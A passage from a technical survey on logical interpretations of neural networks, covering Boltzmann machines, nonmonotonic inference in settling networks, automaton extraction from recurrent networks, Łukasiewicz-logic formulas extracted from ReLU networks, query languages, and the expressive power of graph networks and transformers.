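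Tran and colleagues tested the machine's reasoning by having it search for every assignment that satisfies a formula of the form "the first M atoms are all true, and at least one of the other N is true". With M = 20 and N = 10, there are about a billion assignments, of which 1,023 satisfy the formula. The machine found them all in roughly 68 seconds, after about 7.5 million samples, or 0.75% of the possibilities by their count. With M = 30 the share fell to 0.37%, but that is still some 4 billion samples out of about a trillion assignments, for a formula that a person can solve by inspection. In a preliminary comparison, the method could handle up to about 100 variables, which Tran and colleagues say is well below what symbolic solvers can handle. These results are better evidence that low energy corresponds to truth than that the machine is a good way to reason.

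A further experiment started machines from background rules and then trained them on data. The Logical Boltzmann Machine beat a symbolic learner, an older hybrid and a standard Boltzmann machine on five of seven data sets. On three of those five, its accuracy was less than one percentage point above the standard machine's, for example 96.28% against 95.55% in predicting which molecules cause mutations. The largest margin was 71.84% against 68.54%, on one of the Alzheimer's drug tasks. Training could change the weights that encoded the rules, so the accuracy figures do not show that the trained machines still contained them.

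### Drawing a conclusion by settling

A stable state, treated so far as a model of a formula, can also be read as the conclusion of an inference whose premise is the input. *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 1991) is an early example of this reading. Its basic object is the schema, a list of activation levels between 0 and 1, one for each unit. A network represents a schema when every unit is at least as active as the schema requires. Combining two schemata with "and" means taking the larger value for each unit, since both requirements must hold.

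The inference then works as follows:

1. Take the premise α and set the units to its values.
2. Let the network update, but after each update raise any unit that has fallen below its value in α back to that value. This is called clamping.
3. Continue until the network reaches a state that no longer changes and to which it returns after small disturbances.
4. Conclude β if every unit in that state is at least as active as β requires.

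The input must be clamped because the network could otherwise switch off part of it, and then the premise would not follow from itself. Balkenius and Gärdenfors use Cohen and Grossberg's theorem that a large class of networks with symmetric connections always reaches a stable state, and they argue that the theorem still holds under clamping.

In their example network of four units, unit 2 excites unit 3, and unit 4 inhibits unit 3 more strongly than unit 2 excites it. If the premise switches on units 1 and 2, unit 3 also comes on, so the network yields the conclusion (0, 1, 1, 0). If the premise also switches on unit 4, unit 3 stays off and the conclusion no longer follows. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Inferences that lack this property are called nonmonotonic, and they are common in everyday reasoning. For example, we conclude that a bird flies, then withdraw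 the conclusion when we learn that it is a penguin.

Some rules hold for every network that settles. A premise always follows from itself, because of the clamping, and if β and γ both follow from α, so does their combination. Together, two further rules mean that adding an established conclusion to the premises doesn't change what follows from them. Balkenius and Gärdenfors reported that almost all networks seemed to obey both, but they also constructed a network that breaks them.

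The definition has few requirements, so it covers many networks. Any vector of activations counts as a schema, whether or not it corresponds to anything outside the network. Negation is also awkward because the complement of a schema replaces each value x by 1 − x, which makes a schema with 0.5 everywhere its own complement. The operations form a classical logic only when every unit is strictly on or off.

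### Inhibition nets and the rules of default reasoning

In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, Leitgeb replaced these observations with theorems about a simpler kind of network, the inhibition net, which has on-off nodes and no weights. A node can excite another node or block the connection between two others. A node fires if the input switches it on, or if an active node excites it through a connection that no active node is blocking.

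In one of Leitgeb's examples, node 1 excites nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 blocks the connection from 1 to 2. Suppose nodes 1 to 4 stand for "bird", "flies", "has feathers" and "penguin". The input {bird} leads to the stable state {bird, flies, has feathers}, and the input {bird, penguin} leads to {bird, has feathers, penguin}. The labels are only for illustration, since Leitgeb assigns beliefs to whole patterns of activity, not to single nodes.

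A net without cycles has exactly one stable state for each input and reaches it from any starting state, but a net with cycles may not. Leitgeb describes a net in which two nodes each block the signal the other receives from a node that is always on. Under one input, if both are off at the start, they switch on together, block each other, switch off together and repeat this forever. If only one of them is on at the start, the net stays in that state. The conclusion would then depend on the starting state as well as on the premises, so Leitgeb defines a conclusion only where every starting state leads to the same stable state.

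Where conclusions exist, they obey a rule called cumulativity. If the premises lead to a conclusion, adding that conclusion to the premises leaves the final state unchanged. This is because the added premise switches on only nodes that were already on in the old stable state, so that state is still stable under the enlarged input. Since there is only one such final state, it must be the new one as well. In the bird example, adding "has feathers" to the input {bird} does not change the final state. Nets without cycles also obey a rule called Loop. If A leads to B, B leads to C and C leads back to A, all three have the same final state.

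These rules come from the study of default reasoning. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor 2002, first published in 1990) studies a family of logics for such reasoning, and Leitgeb matches five of them to five classes of inhibition nets. The strongest, in which extra premises never remove a conclusion, matches nets without inhibition. Each match is sound and complete, meaning that every net in the class satisfies all the rules of its logic, and any inference pattern that holds in every net in the class can be derived from those rules.

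This does connect networks to logic, but it describes what all the nets in a class have in common. Cumulativity, for example, holds whether a net's default is that birds fly or that birds swim. To learn which defaults a particular net contains, one still needs to know what its patterns of activity represent.

### Adding a learning rule

The weights in all these inferences are fixed. *The Logic of Hebbian Learning* (Kisby, Blanco and Moss, 2022) added a formula for "after the network learns φ, ψ holds". It used one of the simplest learning rules, which Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. The rule strengthens the connection between two units by a fixed amount whenever both are active.

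Kisby and colleagues give the example of an eight-unit network meant to classify animals by whether they fly. At first it outputs "flies" for birds in general and also for penguins. They then present an orca, a zebra and a panda, which share one input feature with penguins, black-and-white colouring. Other features of these animals activate a hidden unit that suppresses the "flies" output. Each presentation therefore raises the weight of the connection from the black-and-white feature to the hidden unit by 1, and the three together raise it from −2 to 1. After that, a penguin also activates the hidden unit, and the network no longer outputs "flies" for penguins, though it still does for birds in general. The logic represents the change correctly, but the network has learned about colouring, so it would also stop outputting "flies" for a magpie with the same two features as a penguin.

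The 2022 rules are sound, but Kisby and colleagues left open whether they are complete. They made progress with a second paper, Kisby, Blanco and Moss, in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, by repeating the update until further repetition makes no difference to which units activate which. Let Prop(S) be the units that end up active when the units in S are on, and Reach(S) the units one can get to from S by following connections, whatever their weights. After the network has learned A to the limit, the input B activates exactly

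Prop( B ∪ ( Prop(A) ∩ Reach( Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B) ) ) ),

computed in the old network, where ∪ joins two sets and ∩ keeps what they have in common. In words, find where the patterns for A and B overlap, follow the connections onward from there, and add to B every unit of A's pattern that lies on the way. If the patterns have no unit in common, learning A does not change the response to B at all. Every statement about the network after learning therefore translates into a statement about the network before it. Kisby and colleagues checked the proof of the main theorem with Lean 4, a program for verifying mathematics.

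Kisby and colleagues describe their result as the first completeness theorem for any learning policy on neural networks. It depends on having complete rules for the logic without learning, which they did not have for the combination of Prop and Reach. The networks must have on-off units and no cycles, and each layer must connect to every later layer. The theorem does not cover gradient descent with backpropagation, and they call extending it to that case an open question and a major long-term goal.

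In the 2022 paper, Kisby and colleagues presume that everyone agrees which sets of neurons stand for which features, though they call this a major unresolved empirical issue. They add that the interpretation of the neurons is lost once the network updates. In the second paper, they avoid this loss by stipulating that each atom keeps its set of neurons throughout learning, but nothing in ordinary training enforces such a rule.

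### Conditions for a semantic encoding

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, tried to find what these constructions share. Their definition has three ingredients:

- An encoding function assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network. States that differ only in their hidden units get the same set.
- The states that count are those to which the network keeps returning, or which it approaches ever more closely, in the long run. These include stable states but also cycles. The analogy is the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers see alternately as extending outward and inward.
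- An aggregation function combines the interpretations from all these states into one set, usually by taking their union or their intersection.

The network is a neural model of a set of sentences L if the combined set is not empty and every interpretation in it makes L true. It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, the sentences true in all those interpretations are exactly the ones that follow from L.

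The two-unit network is a semantic encoding of "p if and only if q". A network whose only stable state is (1, 1) would be a neural model of that formula, since the formula is true there. But it would not be a semantic encoding of the formula, because p is also true in that state and does not follow from the formula. It semantically encodes "p and q". This second condition rules out describing a network by a weak general rule alone when its stable states fix whether p and q are true.

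The definition does not fix the encoding function. Suppose we read unit q in reverse, so that off means True. The stable states of the two-unit network then stand for "p false, q true" and "p true, q false", and the same network is a semantic encoding of exclusive-or. Both readings assign one atom to each unit and meet every condition. Odense and d'Avila Garcez want encoding functions to be natural, for example so that small changes of state produce small changes of interpretation, but they impose no hard requirement because the right constraints depend on the context. That is reasonable when an engineer is building a formula into a network and has already chosen the reading. For a network that somebody else has trained, choosing between "if and only if" and exclusive-or requires evidence about what makes q switch on, which the stable states do not provide.

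### From built networks to trained ones

In most of these examples, someone started with a formula or a set of rules and worked out the weights. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or leave them in place. D'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that knowledge an engineer has written into the weights may be lost during further training, with no mathematical guarantee against this. Tran and colleagues concede something similar about Boltzmann machines. If the data contain every model of an unknown formula, some setting of the weights represents the formula, but the loss has more than one minimum and training may stop at the wrong one.

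The more basic problem is that many networks in use today are feedforward, so they don't normally settle into a stable state. One can artificially let all the units of such a network keep updating, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez show that a network with k layers then stops changing after k updates. If the input is not held fixed, the first layer depends only on its biases after one update, and the network ends in the same state whatever the input was. If the input is held fixed, the final state is the result of the ordinary forward pass. Each input then has exactly one stable state, so listing these states gives no more information than a table of the function the network computes.

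The theorems of Leitgeb and of Kisby and colleagues about networks without cycles also concern the outcome of a forward pass, except that the input may switch on any unit, not only those in the first layer. Logical interpretations based on energy or on settling into a stable state need a network with feedback.

### Finite automata in recurrent networks

Researchers have looked for logical structure in trained recurrent networks since the early 1990s, mostly by training them on formal languages and extracting finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. The standard objection, which Kolen raised in 1993, was that the researcher creates the states by dividing a continuous space of network activity into regions. If those regions do not correspond to stable states of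 the network, small deviations can grow, and the network and the automaton then behave differently on long inputs.

In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) tried to answer this objection by changing how the networks were trained. They used recurrent networks with 20 units, whose activations lie between −1 and 1, and added random noise to each unit's input during training. A little noise changes the activation a lot near the middle of the range but hardly at all near −1 or 1, so training pushes the units towards the extremes. The noise was proportional to the unit's previous activation, so units that the network did not need could stay near 0.

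The tasks were nine regular languages, which are the languages that finite automata can recognise, and addition in bases 2 and 4. One of the languages, Tomita 3, excludes any string in which an odd number of consecutive a's comes before an odd number of consecutive b's. The networks reached 100% accuracy on every task. In the network trained on Tomita 3, only four of the 20 units were active, and their activity formed eight tight clusters. From any point in a cluster, a given symbol always led to the same next cluster. Oliva and Lago-Fernández wrote these transitions in a table, merged clusters whose differences did not affect later answers, and obtained an automaton with five states, the smallest possible for the language. The other tasks gave the same kind of result.

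The network for addition in base 4 had six active units and 14 clusters. To add 3 and 2 with a carry of 1, for example, it must output 2 and pass on a new carry of 1. The carry is the only information it must keep from one digit to the next, and only one of its units fed back into the recurrent layer. Oliva and Lago-Fernández infer that this unit encodes the carry. This is plausible because the connections match what the task requires, but the researchers report no experiment that changes the unit alone to see whether the sum changes accordingly.

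They also tested whether the clusters were stable. The networks had been trained on strings of at most 100 symbols. They gave 20 networks per task 100 strings of a million symbols each, and accuracy stayed at 100% on the two languages they report. A standard LSTM, a widely used recurrent design, began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on Tomita 3. In a second test, they used random noise to push the activity out of its cluster, sometimes beyond the range the units can normally reach. The activity returned to the expected clusters within a few symbols.

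These clusters are closer to Hoare's loop invariant than to the stable states discussed so far, because each new symbol may move the activity to another cluster. The (statement) "the activity lies in one of the eight clusters" was true at the start and after every step the researchers tried, as initiation and consecution require, but a proof would have to cover every point in the clusters. Still, this is much better evidence than a hand-built encoding, because nobody wrote the five-state machine into the weights.

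It is less clear how far the finding extends. Oliva and Lago-Fernández added noise to make the units nearly binary. In a network trained without noise, a typical unit took values across the whole range from −1 to 1. They also chose tasks that a finite automaton can solve exactly, so they could check the extracted machine against a known answer. Nobody has such an answer for a network trained on photographs or ordinary text.

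## Writing a trained network as a logical formula

Oliva and Lago-Fernández could extract exact automata because they had trained their networks to be nearly binary. A large class of feedforward ReLU networks can be written exactly as formulas without such training, whatever their weights. The formula's truth value equals the network's output on every input. Since outputs can be fractions, the formula must belong to a logic that allows truth values between 0 and 1.

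### Łukasiewicz logic and the ReLU

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed such a logic in the 1920s. It has these connectives, with their values for x = 0.7 and y = 0.6 in the last column:

| Connective | Symbol | Truth value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| negation | ¬x | 1 − x | 0.3 |
| strong disjunction | x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) | 1 |
| strong conjunction | x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.3 |
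| implication | x → y | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.9 |
| equivalence | x ↔ y | 1 − \|x − y\| | 0.9 |

An implication is fully true exactly when its first part is no truer than its second. An equivalence is fully true exactly when both sides have the same value. If x and y are 0 or 1, ⊙ and ⊕ are the ordinary "and" and "or". Łukasiewicz logic can also express the fuzzy "and" that takes the smaller of two values. The strong conjunction ⊙ is stricter when both values lie strictly between 0 and 1. For two half-true sentences, it gives 0, while the other "and" gives one half.

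Strong conjunction is a ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, the same as unit h₂ of network A. Strong disjunction equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), and negation has a weight of −1 and a bias of 1. An engineer can therefore turn any formula into a network by connecting one of these parts for each connective in it.

The opposite direction rests on a theorem by Robert McNaughton. Take a function with n inputs between 0 and 1 and an output between 0 and 1. It is the truth function of some formula of Łukasiewicz logic if and only if it meets two conditions:

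- It is continuous, so it has no jumps.
- It consists of finitely many linear pieces with whole-number coefficients, such as 2x − y + 1.

A ReLU network with whole-number weights always computes a function of this kind, because it only adds, multiplies by whole numbers and replaces negative sums with 0. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that these networks and the formulas of Łukasiewicz logic represent exactly the same functions, as long as inputs and outputs stay between 0 and 1. The paper also gives a procedure for extracting the formula from a network unit by unit.

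### The formula for network A

Network A outputs h₁ − 2·h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1). The procedure uses a clipped unit, σ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)), whose activation always lies between 0 and 1, so it can be read as a truth value.

1. Split each ReLU unit whose sum can exceed 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, x + y can reach 2, so h₁ becomes σ(x + y) + σ(x + y − 1). The unit h₂ is simply σ(x + y − 1). The output is then σ(x + y) − σ(x + y − 1).
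2. Translate each clipped unit by lowering one weight at a time, with the rule σ(f) = (σ(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f − x + 1). For f = x + y, this gives (y ⊕ x) ⊙ 1, which is x ⊕ y. For f = x + y − 1, it gives (0 ⊕ x) ⊙ y, which is x ⊙ y. The same rule turns an output unit σ(u − v) into u ⊙ ¬v.
3. Substitute the formulas for the hidden units into the formula for the output unit.

The result is

(x ⊕ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y).

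To check the formula, let s = x + y. If s is at most 1, then x ⊕ y = s and x ⊙ y = 0, so the formula equals s. Network A also outputs s, because h₂ is 0. If s is at least 1, then x ⊕ y = 1 and x ⊙ y = s − 1, so the formula equals 1 − (s − 1) = 2 − s. Network A outputs s − 2(s − 1), which is also 2 − s. The formula matches network A at every point of the square, including the infinitely many points that are not rows of the truth table.

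The translation also handles the activation of 2 in h₁, which did not correspond to a truth value. Step 1 splits the 2 into 1 + 1, one for "x or y" and one for "x and y".

For x and y equal to 0 or 1, the formula means "x or y, and not both". In classical logic, this is equivalent to "(x and not y) or (y and not x)", but in Łukasiewicz logic the two formulas differ. The second, (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (y ⊙ ¬x), always equals |x − y|. At x = y = 0.5 this is 0, whereas network A outputs 1. Testing fractional inputs is therefore enough to reject the second formula, without looking at the hidden layer. If the network will receive only zeros and ones, its behaviour at 0.5 may be accidental and unimportant, but an exact formula still has to reproduce it.

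### Weights that are not whole numbers

Zhang and Bölcskei point out that training doesn't produce whole-number weights unless someone forces it to. Plain Łukasiewicz logic isn't expressive enough for networks with other weights. For example, no formula can have the constant value ½, because each connective returns 0 or 1 when every atom is 0 or 1.

One remedy is to add operations to the logic. Rational Łukasiewicz logic adds division of a truth value by a whole number, and a further extension adds multiplication by any real number between 0 and 1. Zhang and Bölcskei extend their procedure to both logics, so it also covers networks with arbitrary real weights.

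Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, keep the plain language and add side conditions. Consider the sentence Z ↔ ¬Z, "Z is true if and only if it is not". Classical logic treats it as a contradiction. In Łukasiewicz logic it is fully true when Z equals 1 − Z, so requiring it to be true forces Z to be ½. To obtain x/3, they first introduce an atom T with the condition T ↔ ¬(T ⊕ T), whose only solution is ⅓. A new atom Z then has to satisfy two more conditions:

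- Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z ↔ X, where X has the value of the input x
- Z → T

For x = 0.6, these conditions force Z to be 0.2. The second condition matters when x is 1, because every Z from ⅓ upwards would then satisfy the first.

This is called representation modulo satisfiability. A formula φ and a set Φ of side conditions together represent a function f. For every input, at least one assignment of truth values must make all of Φ fully true, and every such assignment must give φ the value of f at that input. The method is similar to defining a number by an equation instead of writing it out.

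Both approaches assume that inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) removes this restriction by rescaling. If all the relevant values lie between −k and k, a linear function can map them into the range from 0 to 1. With k = 2, for example, network A's output of −1 at x = 2, y = 1 becomes 0.25. Up to such rescaling, ReLU networks with rational weights have the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic with an added constant for every rational number between 0 and 1. These constants are used to represent the weights and biases. The paper also shows that if the network can multiply activations by one another, the matching logic needs a second kind of "and" whose value is the product of its two arguments.

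A computer also rounds its numbers, so the program that runs isn't exactly the mathematical network. According to Heiman and colleagues, a logic with ordinary true-or-false values already matches networks that compute with rounded, floating-point numbers.

### How long the formulas become

The length of an extracted formula depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. Zhang and Bölcskei illustrate this with network A when both inputs are x. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Feeding this output into another copy of the network gives two peaks, and a stack of s copies gives a zigzag with 2^s linear pieces. The formula for one copy, (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), contains x four times, and each extra copy replaces every x with the whole formula. The formula for s copies therefore contains x 4^s times, or 1,024 times for five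 copies.

A network with a single hidden layer can compute the same zigzag with 2^s hidden units, which is 32 for s = 5. But the same procedure turns this network into a formula whose length grows like 2^(2^(s+1)), which is about 18 quintillion for s = 5, up to a constant factor. The deep network's formula repeats one simple step because the network does.

In further experiments, Zhang and Bölcskei generated random formulas, built deep networks from them and translated the networks back. The extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals. Zhang and Bölcskei infer that the procedure can preserve algebraic structure that a trained network has learned from its data. The experiments don't establish this, because the networks were built from the formulas and never trained. Gradient descent might spread the same function over a network's units in a much less orderly way.

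Even a length of 4^s is wasteful, since most of the formula consists of copies. Giving each intermediate result a name avoids them:

z₁ ↔ (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x)
z₂ ↔ (z₁ ⊕ z₁) ⊙ ¬(z₁ ⊙ z₁)

and so on. Each line contains five atoms, so five copies of the network need 25 instead of 1,024. Side conditions make such names possible, and Preto and Finger use them to link the formulas for successive layers. They save space within a unit too. Writing Z ⊕ Z ⊕ … with 500 copies of Z would be very long, but nine named atoms, each double the one before, are enough to build the same value.

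Their earlier paper, *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025), instead starts by dividing the input space into regions where the network is linear. Each hidden unit is either on or off in a region, so the basic algorithm has to go through every combination. A network with two hidden layers of 20 units each and one output has 3·2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 3.3 trillion.

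Zhang and Bölcskei's unit-by-unit method avoids this explosion, but splitting a unit whose activation can reach 1,000 takes 1,001 clipped units. Preto and Finger instead divide the unit's activation by its maximum and multiply the outgoing weights by that maximum, which is the rescaling symmetry seen in h₂. The number of units stays the same, and Preto and Finger prove that both the length of the result and the time to construct it are at most polynomial in the length of the network's description.

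In network A, h₁ has a maximum of 2, so under their method the new unit computes (x + y)/2 and the output becomes twice this value minus 2·h₂. This translation contains the average of x and y where Zhang and Bölcskei's contains "x or y", yet both are exact for every input. An exact translation therefore doesn't show whether the network itself computes a disjunction on the way to its answer.

Preto and Finger also report that their method substantially outperformed the other two on randomly generated networks. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but their program stores weights in ordinary computer formats and approximates them by fractions of limited size, so its output is only as exact as those approximations.

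### Asking questions about a network

Another approach leaves the network as it is and supplies a language for asking questions about it. In first-order logic with summation, or FO(SUM), which Grohe uses for this purpose, variables range over the nodes of the network's graph, and one can add up numbers over all nodes that meet a condition. The value of a node v that is not an input, before its own ReLU, is then

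value(v) = bias(v) + Σ weight(u, v) · ReLU(value(u)),

where the sum runs over all nodes u with an edge to v. The definition refers to itself, but for a network of known depth one can write it out layer by layer.

Grohe's sample query asks which connections make no difference on a given input. Let value′(z) be the value of z in the network without the edge from u to v. The query is

useless(u, v) := edge(u, v) and, for every output node z, value(z) = value′(z).

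Network A has six connections. For the input (0, 1), four of them satisfy the query: the connection from x to h₁, both connections into h₂ and the one from h₂ to the output. Deleting any one of these leaves the output at 1. For the input (1, 1), none of the six satisfies the query. This shows that h₂ matters for (1, 1) but not for (0, 1), which isn't obvious from the weights alone.

Other questions concern only the function that the network computes. *Query Languages for Neural Networks*, by Grohe, Standke and colleagues, expresses these questions in first-order logic over the real numbers, with a symbol F for the network's function. For example, F is robust around an input a if |F(x) − F(a)| < δ for every x closer to a than ε. Someone refused credit could ask for the smallest change to the application that would raise F above 0.9. This language treats the network as a black box, so its formulas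 can't refer to hidden units. FO(SUM) has the opposite limitation, because its variables range over the finitely many nodes, not the infinitely many possible inputs.

Grohe and colleagues prove that if the depth and number of inputs are fixed, FO(SUM) can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic, including robustness. A ReLU network's weights divide its input space into finitely many cells, and the network is linear on each cell. A statement about all real inputs therefore becomes a statement about finitely many cells. Since FO(SUM) is close to the database language SQL, they paraphrase the result as "SQL can verify neural networks." Under the same restrictions, FO(SUM) can also define the integral of the network's function, which the black-box language cannot do.

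Without a limit on depth, FO(SUM) loses this power almost completely. It can then express only those yes-or-no questions about the function that have the same answer for every network. This is because one can stretch any connection into a long chain of nodes without changing the function, and a fixed first-order formula can only cover a limited distance along the chain. Adding recursion solves part of the problem, because the language can then compute the output of a network of any depth. In a restricted version of this extended language, every query runs in time polynomial in the size of the network.

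Some simple questions are still hard to answer. Deciding whether a network's output is ever different from 0 is NP-complete, even for networks with a single input. If no algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, as most computer scientists believe, the polynomial version of the recursive language can't express this question. The question is easy for networks with a fixed depth and a fixed number of inputs, and very small parallel circuits can answer it. But treating these numbers as fixed hides much of the difficulty, because the query has to describe a division of the whole input space into cells. Grohe and colleagues call algorithms for the black-box language notoriously complex, and regard the language mainly as a yardstick for what other languages can express.

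Grohe also describes a way to treat networks that differ only in their wiring as the same, using an equivalence similar to bisimulation, modal logic's notion of sameness. Every network reduces to a unique smaller one that computes the same function. Once networks are reduced this way, and if the reduced weights have a bounded number of digits, the restricted recursive language can express every question about the function that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. With unbounded weights, even the full recursive language cannot express some of these questions.

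### Matching an architecture to a logic

The same idea works for whole architectures, and graph neural networks are the clearest case. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with its atoms as nodes and its bonds as edges. Each node starts with numbers that describe it. Every layer adds up the numbers of a node's neighbours and combines the sum with the node's own numbers. The node receives only the sum, which doesn't show which neighbour contributed what.

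An older algorithm called colour refinement captures what such a network can distinguish. It begins by giving the same colour to all nodes with the same label. It then repeatedly gives different colours to nodes of the same colour if they have different numbers of neighbours of some colour, until nothing changes. For example, colour refinement gives the same colour to every node in a ring of six nodes and in two separate triangles if all twelve nodes have the same label, because each has exactly two neighbours. A graph neural network therefore computes the same numbers at all twelve nodes, whatever its weights.

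A suitable language for these networks should therefore be unable to express "this node lies in a triangle". Graded modal logic cannot express it. Its basic expressions have the form "at least k neighbours satisfy φ" and can be nested, as in "at least two neighbours have at least three red neighbours". These expressions translate directly into the network's arithmetic. If red nodes carry a 1 and all others a 0, "at least two neighbours are red" becomes σ(n − 1), where n is the sum over the neighbours. This is 0 for zero or one red neighbour and 1 for two or more.

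Barceló and colleagues proved that if first-order logic can define a property of nodes, graph neural networks can express it exactly when graded modal logic can. The restriction to first-order logic is necessary because a network can also check whether a node has more red neighbours than blue ones, by giving the two colours opposite signs, and no first-order formula can compare two counts of unlimited size.

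The match is no longer exact when each node also receives a sum over the entire graph, called global readout. These networks can express everything in a larger logic, first-order logic with two variables and counting. Heiman and colleagues report that Hauke and Wałęga recently showed that the networks can also express properties that this logic cannot.

Recurrent graph networks repeat their layers as often as necessary. Grohe's abstract for a workshop at FLOC (2026), a large logic conference, describes a result with Eran Rosenbluth that these networks can emulate every graph algorithm that treats nodes alike whenever colour refinement does, with only a polynomial overhead in time and memory. If each node also starts with a random number, they can emulate every graph algorithm. The random numbers distinguish nodes that would otherwise look alike, so the ring and the triangles no longer look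 the same.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, take a sequence as input. Temporal logic is a natural candidate for describing them because its sentences concern positions in a sequence, for example "an opening bracket occurs somewhere earlier". Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin proved that one simplified kind of transformer, in which each attention head attends to a single earlier or later position, recognises exactly the sets of strings that linear temporal logic can define. Attention in ordinary transformers takes a weighted average over many positions. This allows comparisons such as "more a's than b's so far", so logics for these transformers need some way of counting. Such theorems depend heavily on the details of attention and on the precision of the numbers used in the computation.

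These results all concern what an architecture could compute with some choice of weights. The negative results apply to every trained network, so no amount of training will enable a plain graph network to tell the ring from the triangles. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Suppose researchers train a graph network to mark every atom bonded to at least two oxygen atoms. If those atoms are also the only ones in the training data with four neighbours, the network may learn to count neighbours instead. Both rules can be expressed in graded modal logic, so the theorem does not determine which one the network has learned.

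For ordinary feedforward networks, the matching logic rules out little, because a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. Knowing the logic therefore gives hardly any information about a particular network. To learn more, one has to translate the network's weights, as Zhang and Bölcskei or Preto and Finger do.

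### Is the formula only a change of notation?

A sceptic could accept all of these translations and still deny that they explain anything. Preto and Finger's construction produces a block of formulas for each unit and a few more to link the blocks, so a network with millions of weights yields millions of symbols. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people cannot necessarily interpret large formulas. The weighted sentences extracted from a Hopfield network had the same drawback.

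An exact translation can be hard to read because it has to preserve every accident of training, and its length depends on the logic used. Suppose training gives a unit σ(0.998·x), where a person would have written x. If the logic can divide only by whole numbers, Zhang and Bölcskei's method replaces the unit with 500 units of weight 499 and translates each of them. If the logic allows multiplication by real numbers, the formula is "0.998 times x". Neither version is simply "x", which would be easier to read but slightly wrong.

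However, a formula in a logic comes with rules of inference. A strong conjunction a ⊙ b is never truer than a, because a + b − 1 is at most a. The formula for network A has the form (x ⊕ y) ⊙ …, so the output never exceeds x ⊕ y. If neither input is above 0.1, the output is at most 0.2. This argument covers infinitely many inputs and proves a run-time invariant in the same sense as Hoare's equation.

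*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) takes this further for networks with whole-number weights. If two such networks compute the same function, their formulas are equivalent, and by Chang's completeness theorem the axioms of the logic are enough to transform one formula into the other. For instance, rewriting ¬(x ⊙ y) as ¬x ⊕ ¬y turns Network A's formula into (x ⊕ y) ⊙ (¬x ⊕ ¬y), which describes a network with a hidden unit for "not both" in place of the one for "and". No comparable set of rules is known for transforming one table of weights into any other that computes the same function.

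A researcher can also state a safety property in the same logical language as the network and look for a contradiction. To check whether network A can output 0.9 or more when both inputs are at most 0.3, the researcher adds these three requirements to the network's formula and tests whether any assignment satisfies them all. None does, since x + y is at most 0.6. Preto and Finger say that this kind of verification has already proved feasible for questions about reachable outputs and robustness in some networks.

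## Looking for concepts and logical relations in a network's activity

An exact translation expresses a network entirely in terms of its inputs. Someone who wants to understand an image classifier would prefer statements about digits or overlapping shapes. To make such statements, researchers have to decide what a concept would look like in the network's activations and then search for it there.

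### Where a concept might be

The simplest hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a single unit, as "x and y" corresponds to h₂ in network A. Some units in large networks correspond to a single concept in this way, but many respond to several things that seem unrelated.

One reason is that a layer can represent more concepts than it has units. In *Logical Information Cells I*, Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021) represent three alternatives with two output units, as the points (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), the corners of an equilateral triangle. The test for an alternative multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that alternative's point and adds the two products. The result is 1 if the activations represent that alternative and −½ if they represent either of the others, so a ReLU unit can turn it into 1 or 0. Yet neither output unit stands for one alternative.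 The first is 1 for one of them and −½ for the other two.

Storing more concepts than there are units is called superposition. It works well if the concepts rarely occur together. In this example the alternatives exclude one another. If the first two could occur at once and their activity added up, the state would be (½, √3/2), and both tests would give ½ instead of 1. With all three, the activity would cancel to (0, 0), and the tests would detect none of them.

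A second hypothesis is therefore that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many activations. A single unit is the special case where only one weight is nonzero. Sparse autoencoders are widely used to search for a large set of such directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

A third hypothesis is that some concepts correspond to regions of activity that no weighted sum can pick out. "Exactly one of x and y" is an example at the input of network A, because a single threshold unit cannot compute it. In the hidden layer, the same concept is a direction, given by the weighted sum h₁ − 2·h₂, so different hypotheses can be true of different layers in the same network. Continuous quantities can also be examples. In one of Belfiore and colleagues' networks, which compares two bars on a circle, many early units vary with each bar's angle as sine and cosine waves.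 The activity determines the angle, but the angle is not a weighted sum of the activations.

The third hypothesis is the most permissive, which weakens it as a basis for logic. If any region can count as a concept, every property that distinguishes inputs with different activity has its own region. D'Avila Garcez and Odense raised this problem with unrestricted mappings.

### Decoding and use

To look for a concept, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from a layer's activations. As with the toy code for "John loves the girl", a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Suppose we give network A a third input z and a third hidden unit, h₃ = ReLU(z), whose outgoing weight is 0. A probe can decode z perfectly from the hidden layer, although z never affects the output. Large networks can also carry unused information, because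 an early layer may pass on much of its input whether or not later layers use it.

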